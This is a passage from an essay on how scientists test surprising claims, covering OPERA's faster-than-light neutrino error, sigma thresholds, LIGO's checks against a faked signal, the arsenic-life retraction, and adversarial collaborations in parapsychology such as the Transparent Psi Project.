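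*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the group looked for an error. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in less than a nanosecond. A Swiss institute calibrated the timing equipment at the two ends, and a German one checked it. The physicists put the result at 6.2 sigma, so chance was a very poor explanation. They declined to offer any theory and promised to keep looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects".

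There was already good evidence against the result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth within hours of its light. Had they been faster than light by the fraction OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before it. OPERA also found no sign that speed depended on energy when it compared its own lower- and higher-energy neutrinos. This mattered because the 1987 neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, and only energetic neutrinos might travel faster than light.

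### The loose cable

OPERA asked other physicists to look for a mistake. One possible source of error was the beam. CERN normally sent neutrinos in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, so nobody could tell exactly when each neutrino had left. The group worked out the travel time by comparing the pattern of departures with the pattern of arrivals. To test this method, CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long. OPERA detected twenty neutrinos from them, on average 62 nanoseconds early.

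CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) said that this test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement". The test ruled out a mistake in matching the patterns. But both experiments used the same detector, clock and cables, so a fault in any of these would have affected both equally.

In December 2011, members of OPERA remeasured how long a time signal took to travel down the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre to their underground clock. It took 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February they had found the cause, a badly connected cable. Too little light was getting through, so the electronics at the far end responded late. This made the underground clock run behind, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. They also found that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which partly cancelled the first fault. Together the two faults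 produced an error of about 60 nanoseconds, according to Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*.

A cable that was loose in December might have been tight when the neutrinos arrived, so OPERA checked with LVD, another experiment about 160 metres away in the same laboratory. Cosmic rays produce particles called muons, which sometimes pass through both detectors. The two groups searched their past records and compared when each had detected the same muon. The difference jumped around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the cable. The fault had lasted through all three years of neutrino data, and the groups estimated the timing error at 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9.

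A critic who blames a particular error ought to provide this, though here the claimants did so themselves. A third group, ICARUS, had its own timing system and had detected seven neutrinos from the short pulses, which had travelled no faster than light. In June 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, reported new measurements that agreed with the speed of light.

Outsiders could show that the result was wrong, but only OPERA's members could check the cable. The physicist Matthew Strassler praised their detective work and asked why they had not done it before going public. OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, answered that it was right to publish an "uncomfortable" result and then look for the fault. He had already resigned by then, after a majority of the group's board voted no confidence in him, though fewer than the two-thirds needed to remove him. His answer is good for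 faults that nobody inside the group could think of, but less good for a fibre whose delay the group knew how to measure and had last measured four years earlier.

### How many sigma?

Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only at five sigma, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect about three times in ten million. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argues that using one threshold for every claim makes little sense and proposes a graded list of thresholds. Some of its entries follow.

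| Claim | How surprising? | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | Not at all | 3 sigma |
| Higgs boson | Moderately | 5 sigma |
| Gravitational waves | Not at all | 7 sigma |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | 7 sigma |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously | More than 8 sigma |

Established theory predicted single top quarks, so their absence would have been surprising. Gravitational waves were also expected, but they could arrive at any moment and in many forms. Someone who looks in a million places can expect to find one-in-a-million flukes, so Lyons asks for a higher sigma level to allow for this. Lyons's list of suggested levels also accounts for a discovery's potential impact, separately from its improbability. Lyons offers the numbers to start a discussion, not as rules.

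The convention also has a mathematical weakness, because two results with the same sigma can support opposite conclusions. Suppose one theory predicts 1 event, its rival predicts 10, and physicists count 10. This is a five-sigma result against the first theory, and that count is about 1.2 million times more likely under the rival. Now suppose the experiment runs ten times as long, so the theories predict 10 and 100, and physicists count 31. This is again about five sigma against the first theory, but 31 is so far below 100 that the count is about 120 million times more likely under the first theory than under the rival.

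A high enough threshold would have kept OPERA's 6.2 sigma result from counting as a discovery, but only because the group had recorded too few neutrinos. The calculation combined random error, which shrinks as data accumulate, with an allowance for equipment faults, which does not. With enough neutrinos to make the random error negligible, the same loose cable would have produced a result of nearly ten sigma. Lyons points out that a five sigma result falls to 2.5 sigma if physicists have underestimated the equipment's errors by half. The supposed probability of a fluke then rises from three in ten million to about six in a thousand.

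Lyons reports a better test from the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to work out how large an equipment error would have to be to bring the result back below the threshold, and then ask whether an error of that size is plausible. An error of about 60 nanoseconds was enough to remove OPERA's result altogether. The signal took about 41,000 nanoseconds to travel down the fibre, so a mistake of 0.15 per cent in that one delay would be enough, and such a mistake is much more believable than a failure of relativity.

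### Was the gravitational wave a fake?

On 14 September 2015, LIGO's two detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, recorded a signal lasting a fifth of a second. It looked like the gravitational waves that two merging black holes should produce. Nobody had detected such waves before, and many LIGO scientists assumed that a colleague had planted the signal.

They had good reason, because LIGO regularly added false signals to its data to test its equipment. In an earlier run, LIGO explains, the analysts had agreed to let a few colleagues add false signals secretly and reveal them only when the search was over. A planted signal was therefore much more likely here than in most laboratories, and at first it was more likely than a real wave.

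The managers of the tests could say at once that they had planted nothing. The physicist Matthew Evans then looked for signs that someone else had, and *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain* describes his check. A passing wave changes the lengths of a detector's two arms by slightly different amounts, which alters the laser light reaching its sensors. A control system uses the sensors' readings to push the mirrors back into place, and records the signal at about thirty points along the way. A false signal added partway along would make the later records inconsistent with the earlier ones. Evans calculated what each record should contain, given the light that had reached the sensors, and found no discrepancy.

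Evans also tried the method on two deliberate fakes. The first, added inside the control system, stood out clearly. The second used a laser to push on a mirror from outside, as a real wave would, so it left no discrepancy in the chain. It did appear in the laser's monitor, which had recorded nothing unusual on 14 September. Without these trials, finding no sign of a fake would have been much weaker evidence, because nobody would have known whether the method could detect one.

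LIGO's investigators reported that someone could have plugged a device into a test socket on the electronics that push the mirrors, and that the monitors there were not sensitive enough to detect it (LIGO instrument report, 2015). Inspectors found nothing in the sockets, but they checked eight days after the signal at one site and fifteen days after it at the other.

In *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection*, Evans (2015) worked out what faking the signal would take. The culprits would have to hide a music player or similar device at each site, accurate to a thousandth of a second, and adjust the signal for small differences between the two sets of electronics. They would then need hours alone with the equipment to remove the devices. Evans called this the easiest method he could think of and knew nobody who could do all of it. He concluded only that a fake would have required a conspiracy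 of LIGO's most knowledgeable people, not that it was impossible.

Evidence from outside LIGO later addressed the possible objection that those people were also running the investigation. In August 2017, LIGO and the European detector Virgo recorded two neutron stars merging. A NASA satellite detected a burst of gamma rays about two seconds later, and telescopes around the world then found the fading glow, neither of which anyone inside LIGO could have arranged.

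### Noise that reaches both detectors

LIGO also had to estimate how often noise would imitate a wave by chance. Analysts shifted one detector's data in time against the other's by more than a hundredth of a second, the longest a wave could take to pass between them, so any matching signals in the shifted data had to be coincidences. By repeating this with many shifts, they turned about sixteen days of data into the equivalent of many thousands of years. *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal* (2016) reports less than one false alarm in 203,000 years, or more than 5.1 sigma.

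This method would miss a magnetic disturbance in the atmosphere that shook both detectors at once, because shifting the data would separate its effects on the two detectors. LIGO therefore checked for such disturbances separately, using more than 200,000 channels at each detector that monitor the instrument and its surroundings. Staff had produced magnetic fields, radio waves, sounds and vibrations to measure how strongly the detector and the monitors responded. Based on these tests, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016) concludes that the disturbances recorded around the time of the signal could account for at most 6 per cent of its strength.

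Because LIGO released its data, outsiders could look for faults too. One group subtracted the predicted wave from each detector's record and found that the leftover noise at the two sites was suspiciously similar. Such a similarity would make the estimate of chance coincidences unreliable. In *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with the wave that best fitted the data and found no significant similarity. The critics replied in *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates* (2019) that the difference came largely from the choice of wave.

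If analysts subtract a wave that fits slightly badly, a little of the real wave remains in both records, and the leftovers will look alike. The similarity the critics point to is therefore expected from a real wave as well as from shared noise, so it doesn't help them much. To favour shared noise, they would need a source for it that produced the shape of a black-hole merger and that the monitors did not detect.

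### The arsenic bacterium

The OPERA and LIGO physicists did most of the search for ordinary explanations themselves, but in a famous case from biology, the critics had to do it. In December 2010, a team led by Felisa Wolfe-Simon reported in the journal *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, even in its DNA. All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of DNA's backbone.

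Critics quickly objected that although arsenic resembles phosphorus, its compounds break up easily in water, so a DNA backbone made with it should fall apart. Astronomy's *Science retracts controversial ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) also mentions a more ordinary worry, that phosphate had contaminated the experiment. The bacteria might have lived on traces of phosphate in their food, while some arsenic stuck to the DNA without being part of it. The team's own figures implied that the DNA held 26 times as much phosphorus as arsenic, according to *Widely panned arsenic life paper gets retracted* (2025). The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield blamed the team for not sorting this out, saying, "We shouldn't have to do the thinking for them."

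Redfield then tested the claim anyway. Careful washing would remove arsenic that was only a contaminant, but not arsenic that was part of the DNA. Redfield and her colleagues grew the bacterium, purified its DNA and found no detectable arsenic. Another group found that the bacterium tolerated a great deal of arsenic but could not grow without phosphate. *Science* published both studies in 2012.

Redfield's complaint seems fair. Contamination was an obvious possibility, the original team had the samples, and purifying DNA is routine.

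*Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025. *Authors of controversial 2010 arsenic based life study clap back* quotes the editors' reasons. They had not retracted it in 2012 because they saw no fraud or misconduct, and they still saw none. But their standards had since expanded to allow retracting a paper whose experiments did not support its main conclusions.

The authors objected to the retraction, and Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that they stand by their findings. One of them, Ariel Anbar, told *Nature* that the data contained no mistakes and that people could interpret them in different ways. If journals retracted papers over such disputes, he said, "you'd have to retract half the literature" (also quoted in Slashdot's *Controversial 'Arsenic Life' Paper Retracted After 15 Years*, 2025). The chemist Steven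 Benner, who had doubted the claim from the start, also opposed the retraction. Vergano, in *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, quotes him calling the paper "an object lesson on how wonky results get fixed".

Anbar conceded more than he intended in his defence. If the data fit both arsenic in the DNA and arsenic stuck to it, even accurate data were poor evidence that arsenic was in the DNA. But Benner is right that a paper need not be retracted just because it fails to establish its claim. The retraction may warn newcomers, but it added no evidence on whether the bacterium built its DNA with arsenic, a question already answered in 2012.

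### An agreement about telepathy

In these three cases, everyone knew roughly what a good measurement would look like. Parapsychologists and their critics have often disagreed even about that, so some of them tried to settle the rules before testing.

The best-known attempt concerned the *ganzfeld* (German for "whole field") experiment. A receiver relaxes in an armchair under red light, with halved table-tennis balls over the eyes and hissing in the headphones. In another room, a sender looks at a picture or film clip and tries to transmit it. The receiver then sees four pictures or clips and chooses the one that best matches what came to mind. By luck alone, a quarter of choices should be right.

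In 1985 the psychologist Ray Hyman, a sceptic, and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton each published a review of the early studies. Some of these studies came from Sargent's laboratory in Cambridge, where Blackmore had seen mistakes. Both reviewers agreed that receivers had succeeded more often than chance would explain. Hyman blamed weak procedures. In some studies the receiver handled the same print that the sender had held, which might carry fingerprints or creases. Honorton thought the faults were too minor to explain the scores. He also calculated that it would take more than 400 unpublished failures to cancel out the 28 studies he analysed.

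Instead of continuing the argument, Hyman and Honorton wrote a joint statement in 1986. They agreed that selective publication could not reasonably explain the results, but still disagreed about whether the results were evidence for telepathy. They also agreed that future experimenters should, among other things, prevent any ordinary leak of information, choose targets properly at random, fix the number of sessions and the statistical test in advance, and report everything. Hyman gave up an explanation he could not support, and Honorton accepted that the existing studies were not good enough to decide the matter.

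Honorton's laboratory then ran a computer-controlled version that he thought met the new standards. In 1994 he and the psychologist Daryl Bem reported 106 successes in 329 sessions, or 32 per cent, about three standard deviations above chance. Even under the success rate that fits these data best, they are only about 75 times as probable as they are under chance.

Hyman examined the data and found that clips used as the target only once had a hit rate of 25 per cent, the rate expected by chance, while clips used six or more times had a hit rate of 52 per cent. He suggested that repeated playing wore out the videotape, so a much-used target might look slightly different from the other three clips. He did not show that this had happened, but his explanation predicted a pattern that telepathy did not. The 1986 agreement had named the general danger, a leak of information, but nobody had listed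 worn tapes as a way it could occur.

Later reviews disagreed. In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined thirty newer studies and found no reliable effect. In 2021 Patrizio Tressoldi and Lance Storm combined 113 studies from more than forty years, using methods they had fixed in advance in 2020, and found a small effect. But a review is only as reliable as the experiments in it, and fixing its methods in advance cannot correct an older experiment that leaked information to participants.

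### Nine experiments on seeing the future

In 2011 Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show precognition, the ability to sense future events. In the first, 100 students at Cornell University saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer decided where to put the picture only after the guess. Students guessed correctly 53.1 per cent of the time when the picture was erotic, but did no better than chance with other pictures.

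A team led by the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers made two criticisms. One was that Bem had tested several kinds of picture. If a researcher tests five kinds and there is no effect for any of them, the chance that at least one will pass the usual test for significance is about 23 per cent. Bem replied that he had predicted the effect for erotic pictures from the beginning. Readers in 2011 could not check this, because Bem had not registered the prediction anywhere.

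The other criticism concerned the likelihood ratio. Calculating one requires saying what precognition predicts, but Bem's hypothesis did not specify a success rate. Wagenmakers and his colleagues used a standard assumption that allowed for large effects, and concluded that most of the nine experiments provided weak evidence or none. Bem and two statisticians, Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson, answered that nobody expected large effects in this field. Using an assumption that favoured small effects, they found that the nine experiments together supported precognition by more than 10,000 to 1.

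The first experiment, which included about 1,560 guesses about erotic pictures, shows how much this choice matters. If precognition could produce any success rate from 50 to 100 per cent, all equally likely, the likelihood ratio in its favour is only about 1.3, because most of those rates would yield far more correct guesses than the students made. If it could produce only rates from 50 to 56 per cent, the ratio is about 10. Bem's side had the stronger argument here, since casinos could not have stayed in business if people could guess right 90 per cent of the time. But both calculations compare precognition only with chance and leave out error and deception, the more serious rival explanations in Mrs Stewart's case.

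*International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* recounts that other researchers tried to repeat Bem's experiments and failed, and lists his paper among the events that led psychologists to reform their methods. Bem had used the ordinary procedures of his field, and many psychologists found it easier to doubt those procedures than to believe in precognition. In 2015 Bem and three colleagues combined 90 experiments and again reported a small positive effect, so both sides could still cite many studies.

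### A test that both sides designed

The Transparent Psi Project tried to end this stalemate for one experiment. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, asked a panel of researchers, some who believed in Bem's effect and some who did not, to agree on how to repeat his first experiment. Before anyone collected data, the panel had to approve the design, including the analysis and what each possible result would mean. The team then added precautions against mistakes or dishonesty by its own members.

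| Precaution | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The team registered the design and analysis publicly in advance. | Choosing a favourable analysis afterwards |
| The software sent every guess straight to a public store of data. | Altering results or leaving out bad sessions |
| A public report updated itself as the data came in. | Hiding an unwelcome result |
| Experimenters used checklists, kept logs and filmed practice sessions. | Departing from the agreed procedure |
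| Outside auditors checked the project. | Errors or fraud that the team had missed or committed |

More than 2,000 people in several countries made about 37,800 guesses about erotic pictures, and 49.89 per cent of the guesses were right. By luck alone, about 18,900 would have been right, give or take 97. The actual number was about 40 lower. If Bem's rate of about 53 per cent had been correct, it would have been about 1,160 higher than expected by luck.

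Even these precautions did not prevent every error. After publication, James Kennedy, who had experience auditing clinical trials, reviewed the whole project. He found errors in the paper, including departures from the protocol that it had not properly reported, and the team published a correction. Kennedy could examine the project soon after it ended because the team had made so much of it public, whereas it took decades to expose Soal.

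### What can each side still dispute?

An agreement of this kind gives the claimant a finite task, carrying out a list of precautions the critics have approved. It also makes a failure harder to explain away. Suppose a believer on the panel said beforehand that the experiment had a 95 per cent chance of succeeding if the effect was real and a 5 per cent chance if it was not. If the experiment fails, she should divide her odds on the effect by 19. If she blames the conditions instead, she has to explain why she approved them.

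She could say instead that the effect is real but smaller than Bem thought. The project's results do not rule out a true rate of, say, 50.2 per cent. Distinguishing that from chance at three sigma would take more than half a million guesses, or about 31,000 people making eighteen each. But Bem's own result would then have been mostly luck, and would no longer be much reason to look for the effect.

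Another reply, which is harder to test, is that the experimenters' doubts suppressed the power. Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, argues that research on psychic powers leads to a paradox that calls into question whether the scientific method suits it. If minds can influence events at a distance, the experimenter's mind might influence the experiment, and nobody could shield the experiment from it. This would be a difficulty if such powers existed. Believers can also use it to excuse any failure, so those who rely on it should say in advance which experimenters would get a positive result, and let auditors watch them.

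If the project had succeeded, the panel's sceptics could still have suggested a fault that no member had thought of, as Hyman did with the tapes. But because they had approved the design, they would have had to say what the fault was and help to test for it, and they could no longer have complained about precautions they had forgotten to request. People outside the panel had made no such commitment, although they would still have needed a reason to think that its sceptical members had missed something.

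A negative result can also be wrong if a software error hides a real effect. LIGO's staff could plant a fake signal to check that they would notice a real one. Parapsychologists have no confirmed case of precognition to practise on, but they could run a similar test. An auditor could secretly alter the program in one laboratory so that 53 per cent of guesses came out right, then see whether the analysis detected the effect.
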